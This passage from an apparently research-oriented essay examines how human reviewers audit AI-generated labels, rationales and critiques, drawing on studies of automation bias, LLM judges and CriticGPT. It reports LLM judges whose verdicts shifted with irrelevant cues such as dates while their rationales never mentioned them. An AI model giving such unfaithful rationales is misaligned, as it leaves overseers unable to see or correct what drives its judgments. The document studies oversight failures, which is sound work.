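The cost of checking can differ greatly between two rationales for the same wrong label. Suppose the model labels the hedged Moon response "complies" and writes this rationale:

"The response is suitably cautious, because astronomers still disagree about whether the Moon causes the tides."

The label depends on one factual claim, which any encyclopedia shows is false. A reviewer who looks it up will also learn that the question is settled, so she can reject the label.

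The rationale in the original example is much harder to use:

"The response does not overclaim. It acknowledges that other factors contribute, which is accurate, and it leaves room for new evidence."

A reviewer can easily confirm that the remark about other factors is true, but doing so doesn't test the label and may make her more confident in it. The rationale's error is that it doesn't mention that the response should have sounded sure. To notice this, she has to go back to the principle, decide whether the question is settled, and judge whether the wording is too weak. She would have to do the same work without the rationale, whereas she can accept the label with one click.

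If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, reviewers should catch the first error more often with a rationale than without one, and should often accept the second. This prediction comes from experiments with mazes and may not hold for alignment labels.

Rationales for "complies" are also likely to be harder to check than rationales for "violates". When a model finds a violation, it can quote the offending phrase for the reviewer to check. Otherwise it can only describe what is good about the response, and a true description of its merits doesn't rule out a fault elsewhere. Fok and Weld note a similar imbalance in mazes, where a drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. Most items in a set of good examples will be labeled "complies", so an audit may consist mainly of the rationales that are harder to verify.

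### Results that cost alone doesn't explain

Much of the disagreement comes from how hard the explanations are to check. Written arguments for law school questions helped so little because following the argument is about as hard as solving the question. The benefit of quoted evidence in Jain and colleagues' experiment also fits this pattern, since a rater can compare a quotation with a sentence in seconds.

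This account has more trouble explaining why raters accepted many more wrong answers when they saw the same kind of evidence together with the AI's reasoning and judgments, since the evidence was as easy to check as before. It could explain this if it counted the effort of relying on the AI as well as the effort of checking it. A rater who sees only quotations must reach a verdict herself, whereas a rater who also sees a conclusion can adopt it without effort.

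Saving effort can't be the entire explanation, because people don't always save effort when they defer. In Si and colleagues' study, participants who had both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than those with the passages alone. Their written comments suggest that they mostly relied on the passages. But they were right on 43% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group the gap is uncertain, but we would expect it if the explanation changed how they read the passages. Anchoring or confirmation bias would have that effect even on a reviewer who was working hard.

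The two studies of payment also disagree. Money reduced overreliance in the maze study, but Jain and colleagues found no such reduction when they offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unassisted raters were correct 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. Raters who saw reasoning and judgments still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters, with or without the bonus. The results may differ because extra effort reliably solves a maze, whereas a rater can work hard on an obscure sentence and remain unsure. Average accuracy was also around 70%, so many raters may have thought they couldn't reach 80%.

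The safest inference is that audits should not show reviewers the model's rationale or judgment. Reviewers can probably see the developer's principle, the response and independent facts about the topic without much harm. In the Moon example, an encyclopedia passage would show the reviewer that the question is settled but leave the label to her. This may not work as well for a principle about tone or kindness, because no quotation can settle whether a response follows it.

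### Influences that a rationale leaves out

Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases. They allow that an explanation that faithfully reveals a model's reasoning might help people debug the model or predict its behavior elsewhere. Finding a principle the model has misread is that kind of task, but rationales can help with it only if they reflect what actually produced the labels, and experiments with LLM judges show that they often don't.

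Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two responses and give a brief reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added a note about each response, such as that it was written in 2025 or in 1950, and then ran the same pairs with the notes swapped.

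On the question-and-answer pairs, GPT-4o chose the first response 72 times out of 100 when the note dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950. With the dates reversed, it chose the first response 42 times, so at least 30 verdicts must have changed because of the dates. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the notes attributed it to a person and the other to a language model, and 61% when the attributions were reversed. Neither model mentioned the notes in any rationale. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

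*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, found exceptions. It tested six judges with notes on date, source, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The most extreme result on dates was for Claude 3 Haiku, whose rate of choosing the first of two stories differed by 71 percentage points depending on which had the recent date. It never mentioned the date. On factual questions, two open models mentioned dates more often, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Their verdicts still moved by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the date didn't remove its influence. On the stories, they mentioned dates in 0% and 5% of rationales, though their verdicts moved almost as much. Judging whether a response follows a principle about honesty or tact is perhaps more like judging a story than answering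 a factual question, so a developer who found that rationales mentioned such influences on factual items couldn't assume they would when judging by principles.

The design has limits. A judge could reasonably consider the date of a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated. The fault is that the judge does so without mentioning it. The prompts asked for a short reason, and *The Silent Judge* put the verdict before the reason, which may encourage the judge to justify a verdict it has already given. None of the seven judges across the two studies is a current model, and newer ones may disclose more of what influenced them. But judges in many working systems also give brief reasons, and a reviewer can't tell from a few fluent sentences whether the judge left out something that influenced its verdict.

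Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn this concern into a test that a developer could run. They treat a judge as reliable if an irrelevant cue, such as a label naming the source, makes no difference once the texts are fixed:

Pr(verdict | texts, cue) = Pr(verdict | texts)

They require the chance of each verdict to be the same with the cue as without it, and the explanation to be just as stable. To measure this, they compare a judge's behaviour when it sees no labels, correct labels, swapped labels and an official-looking but meaningless badge. When the verdict stays the same, they also check whether the explanation has moved towards the label, since a judge might keep its answer but change its reasons to suit. Their judges compared pairs of summaries from a set of 1,000 and shifted substantially under false labels and badges.

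Tapwal and colleagues made model judges markedly less sensitive to cues by having them work in a fixed order. The judge first writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores each summary from the notes alone before ranking the summaries. The method might also make rationales more useful to auditors, who could check the quotations separately from the verdict, but Tapwal and colleagues designed it for the judges and didn't test whether it helps human readers.

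In the invented audit, the rationales happen to reveal how the model reads the principle, and a reviewer who reads enough of them can see it in phrases such as "leaves room for new evidence". A different model might label responses "complies" because they resemble its own writing, yet mention accuracy and openness in every rationale. Reviewers could read all 500 and find them sensible. The developer would do better to change one feature of a response at a time and see whether the label changes. If the model switches to "violates" when the caveats are removed from the Moon response, the caveats drove the label, whatever reason appears in the rationale.

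## How do reviewers respond to a model's critique?

Unlike a label or a rationale, a critique contains no verdict. The model lists alleged faults in a response, and the reviewer decides whether they are real and how much they matter. For the hedged Moon response, a useful critique might be "The phrase 'some part in the tides' makes a settled question sound open." The reviewer can compare the phrase with the principle and choose the label herself. In experiments, people who had a critique reported more faults than people who didn't, but most of the extra faults were ones the critique had listed.

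Some fact-checkers saw arguments for both sides, but a critique usually argues only against the response. A critic (a model that writes critiques) may therefore criticize a sound response too.

### Eight critiques and a button

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labelers to find as many faults as they could in short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. Half the labelers worked alone. The others also saw up to eight critiques by a model, each with the model's own score for how helpful the critique was. They could click to copy a critique into their answer and then edit it.

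A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest. Some of these people deliberately hid a flaw in their summary and noted what it was, so the researchers had a record of some of the flaws.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found in the misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
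| Reported faults that the summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labelers with critiques reported about 50% more faults and took little extra time. The share of valid faults held steady, which suggests that they were not accepting every critique. But because they reported more faults, they also reported more invalid ones, rising from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary based on the figures in the table. The people who judged validity could also have been wrong, and Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

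Assisted labelers adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unaided labelers wrote themselves, and edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They had about 50% more critiques in total than unaided labelers, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. They may have searched less, or the model's critiques may have covered faults they would have found anyway.

### Contractors and CriticGPT

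McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, turned to computer code, where judging faults is less a matter of taste. They trained a GPT-4-class model, CriticGPT, to quote pieces of a program and comment on what was wrong with them. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

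In the assisted condition, the contractor's form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often added their own. Other contractors then rated the finished critiques without knowing who had written them.

The assisted contractors wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors who had never seen its comments. So the assisted contractors removed some of the model's invented or trivial complaints but kept others. Raters preferred the assisted critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's to the same human ones 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

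McAleese and colleagues also ran a test close to an audit of training data, using a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Where the critic alleged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second reviewers checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The difference may overstate how much critiques helped reviewers find real faults. The critic had selected the answers in the first group, which may have been worse, and there was no answer key, so some of the 24% may be false faults that the reviewer accepted.

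In another test, the researchers did know the correct answers. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed the problem's tests, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly, probably because the critic couldn't spot the bugs either.

### Accepting a false fault

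Suppose one response in the invented audit is "Yes. The Moon's gravity is the main cause of the tides." It complies with the principle, but a critic that reads the principle as "always hedge" writes, "The response overclaims. It does not mention the Sun or leave room for other explanations." The reviewer confirms that the response doesn't mention the Sun. If she therefore accepts the whole critique, she will label a good response "violates".

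In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons in view. The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, 17 of them too harsh and nine too generous. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the planted errors. The experts objected to 40% of the harsh scores and 51% of the generous ones, compared with 10% of the AI's sound scores. In 17% of cases, they moved their own score towards the planted one.

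The experts failed to object to more than half of the unfair criticism, but they seldom changed their own scores to match it. Recording their scores before seeing the AI's may have protected them from anchoring. Because the AI gave a score along with its reasons, the study can't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of the score. It also had only 26 planted errors, too few to show whether harsh mistakes are harder to catch than generous ones.

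People who use AI critics at work also see them report faults that aren't there. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of software developers, 32% said the AI made wrong comments because it lacked unstated context about the project. The critic in the invented audit similarly lacks information about what the developer meant by the principle. A reviewer who has that information can reject the critic's complaint about the Moon response if she goes back to the principle instead of checking only whether the complaint is factually true.

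### Overlooking what the critique leaves out

The critic might write of the original hedged response, "The response does not explain how the Moon causes tides." This is true, but the principle is about honesty, and a short answer needn't explain the mechanism. The reviewer checks the critique carefully, sensibly dismisses it, and labels the response "complies", but she misses the hedging.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found signs of anchoring in an experiment with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The developers reviewed small programs into which the researchers had inserted faults, sometimes alone and sometimes starting from a ChatGPT review that they could edit. On average, they kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised.

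ChatGPT's reviews contained an average of 42% of the inserted faults. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, exactly the same as developers who worked alone. If the assisted developers had kept ChatGPT's 42% and found half of the remaining faults, as they might have done unaided, they would have reported about 71%:

42% + (50% × 58%) = 71%

This calculation is rough because it mixes a mean with a median, and because ChatGPT may have found the easier faults, leaving ones that people would often miss anyway. But the developers' comments also suggest that ChatGPT steered them. Those who worked alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total. Those given ChatGPT's reviews commented on only 371, although they each reported more issues on average. The additional issues were mostly minor. The assisted reviewers concentrated on the same places, so adding more of them would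 have revealed less than adding more unaided reviewers.

In another condition, developers received a review that listed every inserted fault and believed an AI had written it. They typically reported all the faults, so their results depended heavily on the list they started from. A current model would probably give them a better list than ChatGPT did in 2024, and the average review would improve, but the list would still be least likely to help with the model's own mistakes.

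Evidence from translation is more hopeful. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professional translators corrected machine translations, some with possible errors highlighted. Like a critique, a highlight directs attention, but it gives no argument. The highlights influenced where translators made changes, but translators also edited text outside them.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, directly tested whether people notice errors that an AI has not marked. Professional translators scored translations from English into German, and a GPT-4-based system had already marked errors in some of them. The researchers damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. Translators with the AI's marks found the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for translators without them. However, the damage was crude. The researchers'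 example changes "postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Subtler flaws, such as slight overcaution in a polite sentence, are much easier to miss.

Even in this experiment, the results were less favourable when measured by the translators' scores. Translators without AI marks scored the damaged translation below the intact version 86% of the time, compared with 76% for those with AI marks. The marks had lowered the average score of the intact versions, which may explain part of the difference.

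### Treating an item without a critique as sound

In this case the critic leaves no comment on the hedged Moon response, because the response fits the critic's interpretation of the principle. The reviewer has hundreds of items to get through, assumes the critic has checked this one, and marks it "complies". The missing comment has the effect of a proposed label, but gives her no rationale to question. She has made an omission error, as Skitka's students did.

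In Zouhar and colleagues' study, AI-assisted translators marked no errors in 88% of the passages that the AI had left unmarked. Like any adoption rate, this figure means little unless we know how often unaided translators left the same passages unmarked. The unaided translators marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage, so they left at least 55% of all passages unmarked, and presumably a larger share of the easy ones.

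The researchers took the 88% as a reason to skip unmarked passages, which would have saved nearly a quarter of the budget and changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. Skipping them is reasonable when the aim is to rank systems, but in the invented audit it would remove the Moon item from review, as routing by confidence would. McAleese and colleagues' check of "flawless" answers had the same gap, because the second reviewers who were given critiques saw only answers in which the critic had alleged a problem.

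A model may also be least likely to criticise work that resembles its own. Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method favours translation systems built on the same model as the AI that marks the errors. Both the AI alone and the translators who used its marks ranked a GPT-4 system first. With self-generated alignment data, one model may write both the responses and the critiques, so a critique that finds no errors would be weak evidence that a response is sound. This is an inference from translation that none of these studies tested on alignment data.

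A developer could make the critic comment on every item so that none is left blank. Saunders and colleagues did this, requiring their model to critique even perfect answers. But this gives reviewers nonexistent faults to reject, and it can wear them out. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 53% of developers complained that comments were too long or complex, and 39% complained that there were too many.

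### Faults that are easier to check, or an agenda set by the model

The case for critiques is that checking a fault is usually easier than finding it, and a critique that quotes the offending phrase often meets Fok and Weld's test of verifiability. The rise from 27% to 45% in hidden flaws found is good evidence for this, because the authors had recorded those flaws beforehand. The case is strongest where the reviewer can check the critique independently, for example against the source text or by running a program, but alignment data sometimes offers no way to do this.

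However, reviewers who are given critiques tend to edit the model's list of faults. They can delete a false fault, as CriticGPT's contractors often did, but the list doesn't help them find faults the model missed. A model that has misread a principle will miss the same kind of fault every time.

A second round of criticism might reduce the model's influence over which issues reviewers consider. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports experiments in which people judged critiques of critiques, and suggests that this shifts their attention from details to general principles. A reviewer who had to ask whether "does not mention the Sun" is a fair complaint might return to what the principle requires. But this is a proposed mechanism, and a second critic with the same misreading might defend the first.

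Field data are unlikely to settle the dispute. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) analyses 54,713 review comments that three coding agents posted on GitHub, and describes developers' responses to such comments as still underexplored. Even a complete record of those responses would omit any faults that both the agent and the developer missed.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by using responses with two known, subtle faults and a critique that names only one of them, chosen at random. If critiques only make faults easier to check, reviewers with a critique should find the unnamed fault as often as reviewers without one. If critiques determine what reviewers look for, they should find it less often. Choosing the named fault at random would also rule out the possibility, left open by Tufano and colleagues' result, that the faults missing from the list were harder to find. For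 blank items, researchers could show two groups the same flawed responses without comments and tell only one group that a critic had checked them. If that group passes more of the responses, its reviewers are treating the lack of comments as a judgment that the response is sound.

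## Which reviewers, errors and working conditions make wrong suggestions harder to catch?

In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, reviewers missed wrong suggestions most often when they had to understand a rule to see the mistake. Most reviewers caught mistakes they could find by comparing a figure with a table. The experiment also tested whether pay, extra work and attitudes to AI affect how many errors people catch.

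Each participant saw ten tables, each with one suggested figure, such as a company's Scope 3 emissions for 2020 (indirect emissions other than those from the energy it buys). Experts had already established the right figures. The rules for a valid figure appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. For example, the figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes.

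The researchers randomly varied three things. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while others only had to mark it. The first three suggestions each participant saw were either all correct or all wrong. Half were offered a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. Everyone then saw the same seven tables in random order, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones, and only these tables counted towards the scores.

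A participant who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%. Participants averaged about 67%, so they were not just accepting everything, but they still misjudged about a third of the suggestions. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the suggestions caused.

### Slips and misunderstandings

| Error in the suggested figure | How a reviewer could find it | Share who caught it |
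|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | Compare the figure with the table | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or scope | Check the row and column | About 77% |
| Figure that the rules exclude | Apply the rules to the table | 31% |

A model that misreads a principle makes errors of the third kind. The Moon rationale describes the response accurately, just as an excluded figure may really be in the company's table, so the reviewer has to reread the principle to catch the error. At a similar step, 69% of participants in Beck and colleagues' study failed even though the rules were on the screen.

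The first two kinds of error also occur in alignment data. A rationale might quote a sentence that the response doesn't contain, or a label might belong to a different item. Reviewers would probably catch most of these slips. A developer could then trust the reviewers too much, because a team that catches 80% of slips may still catch few misreadings.

The low figure for misunderstandings doesn't prove that people deferred to the AI. On a table from BlackBerry, the AI's suggestion was right, but seeing this required knowing that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, from their energy contracts or from the average for the local grid. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, whereas people who deferred to the AI would have accepted the suggestion and been right. Many apparently didn't understand the rules well enough to judge either table, with or without a suggestion.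 If so, hiding the model's label would not have helped them much, and an audit team would first have to teach reviewers what the principle means.

The percentages may also depend heavily on a few tables. The scored tables contained only four wrong suggestions, covering four kinds of error, so the 31% may reflect one particularly confusing report. The gap between 31% and 77% is large, but only more examples would show how well it holds for misunderstandings in general.

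### Reviewers who like AI

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues asked some participants six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. More sceptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. This pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

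The researchers could not assign attitudes at random and had attitude data for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants, so some other trait could explain part of the difference. Sceptics also had an advantage because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If a model labels 97% of items correctly, a reviewer inclined to disagree will mostly reject correct labels and may be less accurate overall than a more trusting colleague. She could still be the better auditor, because she is more likely to object to the few wrong labels.

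Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the people who liked AI most. Beck and colleagues regard these participants, who were the majority, as typical of the crowdworkers a project would normally recruit. The researchers also point out that people who develop AI tend to think well of it and may miss more errors when they check such systems themselves. The same problem seems likely with alignment data, where reviewers often work for the developer or one of its contractors. A short survey before hiring would cost little, though a team of sceptics would need someone to weed out their false objections.

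### When a correction costs extra work

Participants who had to supply the right figure marked fewer suggestions as wrong. Beck and colleagues say in their abstract that this requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. But these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a small but statistically significant gain (p = .028). Accuracy did not differ in the regression, which also accounted for participants' characteristics.

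The requirement therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not they had good reason to. Some may also have found, while looking for the right figure, that the suggestion was correct.

This trade is worse for an audit than the accuracy figures suggest. A second reviewer can restore a label that someone wrongly rejected, but nobody rechecks a wrong label that a reviewer accepted, so the developer loses evidence of the misreading. Many review tools probably create the same imbalance, since accepting a label takes one click and changing it may require a new label and a reason. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects. A developer could also ask for a short reason with every label, including "complies", so that objecting takes no more work than agreeing.

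### Early errors and bonuses

Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make participants more careful with the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table on its own. A third possible explanation is that some people missed the early errors and so had no reason to become wary. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that reviewers will work out a model's reliability from the first few items.

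The bonus didn't help either. It was small and only the top 10% could win it, so it might not have motivated anyone. Beck and colleagues also suspect that participants were already trying hard and that the task itself limited their performance. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong suggestions and 55 on screens with right ones, so the errors did not slow them down.

### Twenty minutes of research

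Participants in the emissions study had about a minute per table and little knowledge of the subject. Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time. They hired 106 UK freelancers, who had already completed a shorter version of the task, to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

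Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then revised their estimate after reading a detailed answer from GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Finally, participants researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and gave a last estimate. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

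When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it and, on average, even more confident after doing their own research. The research still had some value, since they moved less towards wrong answers than right ones.

Participants' notes suggest how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted the model and took finding nothing as support. After researching a question that the model had got wrong, one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues think that participants also became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even one that did not settle the question. The true remark about other factors could have this effect on a reviewer of the Moon item.

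The model's research questions did not help participants, who were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, experts judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Reviewers who let a model plan their checks may check the wrong things, much as people given a critique tend to focus on the faults it lists.

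Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the questions with web searches and no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 among people who saw only its answers. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The model's answers seem to have brought nearly everyone close to its own score of 75%, including people who might have beaten it. This is only suggestive, because the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. But an audit depends on its best reviewers, and this kind of convergence would make them hard to identify.

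Participants in a second wave still became more confident in the model's wrong answers, even though they could earn $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 for each question completed. Few researched for longer than 20 minutes, although the instructions allowed it. The first wave had no such bonus but also had different instructions, so comparing the waves can't isolate the effect of money. Together with the null results from Beck and colleagues and from Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, the second wave's result suggests that a bonus is a poor substitute for a better procedure, though the maze study is an exception.

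Recchia and colleagues' participants resemble paid reviewers more closely than most crowdworkers do, because they were selected, were reasonably paid, and worked for weeks. However, the questions were deliberately outside their knowledge, and their first estimates were hardly better than guesses. Relying on a model that is usually right can be sensible in that situation. Reviewers of alignment data can judge many items without specialist knowledge, so they may defer less than these participants did on ordinary conversations and about as much on medical or legal ones. The researchers caution that the effect may be weaker when the judges are experts.

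The first estimates also qualify the advice to have reviewers judge before they see the model's label. Participants recorded a judgment first, but before doing any research. A first judgment probably offers little protection unless the reviewer has had enough time and information to form a considered one.

### Why people sometimes beat the model

In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk with a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. They thought strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed, but Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found signs of a simpler explanation.

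On factual exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.52 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.60. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages at all. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations needn't have caused the errors. But the pattern is consistent with participants answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. A person and a model working this way could outperform either one alone, even if the person couldn't recognise when the model was wrong.

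This strategy wouldn't have helped with Bowman and colleagues' other task, in which people answered questions about a long story without time to read it all. On that task, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy, so the simple explanation accounts for only part of the original result.

If the benefit comes mainly from people supplying facts the model lacks, it will shrink as models learn more. To test what happens when people have few such facts, Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 crowdworkers each answered four specialist questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who talked with it were right significantly less often, 69% of the time, and those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time.

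Each of the 192 participants in Recchia and colleagues' study had one question that the model had answered wrongly in earlier testing, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. These methods depend on the model being inconsistent, so they would seldom expose the error of a model that consistently read a principle as "always hedge".

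Alignment reviewers may have an advantage that Recchia and colleagues' participants lacked, which is knowing what the developer meant by the principle. A better model wouldn't necessarily know this, because the developer's intention may not be written down anywhere. For the same reason, reviewers know it only if the developer has explained the principle carefully, ideally with examples of responses that look acceptable but aren't.

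### Experience in medicine

Radiologists have years of training in the judgments they make, so studying them is a good test of whether expertise protects people from wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

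| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a developer who only looked at those cases would miss the effect of experience. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. When the suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

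These figures probably overstate how often radiologists would be misled in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying them directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The suggestions were also wrong for 30% of the 40 mammograms. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the radiologists may have made some of the same errors on difficult images without one.

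*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when they saw its findings. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

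Experience protected reviewers completely in the second study but only partly in the first. The task may explain part of the difference. A false alarm about an aneurysm points to a particular spot, where an expert can look and see a harmless vessel. A suggested BI-RADS grade is harder to refute because it is an overall judgment, and alignment labels such as "complies" are more like the grade. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since the aneurysm study had only 30 readings per group.

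Experts may be more vulnerable when the suggestion comes first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research by Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that physicians and lay people both deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Explanations written by a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians when shown first.

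Systematic errors also mislead clinicians. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which predictions from a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their baseline. Adding explanations raised accuracy to 63.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant. A misread principle is also a systematic error, and trained clinicians did not reliably compensate for one even when they had the explanation.

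It is less clear who would count as an experienced reviewer of alignment data. Radiologists can sometimes learn from a biopsy or a later scan whether they were right, but reviewers of model-written labels may never find out. Over years of accepting labels, they could learn the model's reading of a principle instead of the developer's. Practice improved the unaided accuracy of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, but they were judging facts, which can be looked up. The most useful experience is probably judging responses without a model's labels and discussing disagreements with the people who wrote the principle.

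### Pressure and long sessions

Researchers often expect time pressure to make deference worse, though few of the experiments here varied it directly. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomized trial of automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis. The trial's registry entry on MedPath lists time constraints, financial incentives that favour speed, and fatigue as conditions that can make the bias worse. But the trial compares doctors who receive faulty advice with doctors who receive error-free advice, so it can't measure how much these conditions matter. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to evaluate six written cases and tested whether a prompt could reduce automation bias, on the premise that the training may not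 be enough.

Work that Beck and colleagues cite found that people anchored more on an AI's suggestions when they had less time to decide. In Beck and colleagues' own data, total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. Once they controlled for other characteristics, people who took longer accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones. Slow workers may be more careful people, so this doesn't show that giving everyone more time would help. Recchia and colleagues' participants had 20 minutes per question and still became more confident in wrong answers.

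Long sessions may matter as much as time per item. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which people became slightly less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. If alignment reviewers behave similarly, they will object to fewer responses towards the end of a session, and a proposed label of "complies" would also make them less likely to object.

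Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten emissions tables were too few to reveal much fatigue. At their participants' pace of about 55 seconds per table, one person would need more than seven and a half hours to review the 500 items in the invented audit. The developer could divide the items among several reviewers and give each a different random order. Reviewers would still tire, but they wouldn't all be tired when they reached the questions with settled answers, so the misreading would be more likely to show up in the results.

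## If the model is usually right, what does an audit lose when reviewers defer?

A reviewer who knows that the model is more accurate than she is has a good reason to agree with it. Relying on her own judgment instead would make the labels she approves less accurate. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was 87.7% accurate, compared with 75.1% for a typical unaided rater and 80.6% for the majority vote of several. Raters would have done best by copying the AI, except on sentences where its confidence was low.

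Deferring to a model that is usually right can be reasonable and still ruin the audit, because an audit exists to find the model's errors and a reviewer who always agrees with the model finds none.

### The evidence for deferring

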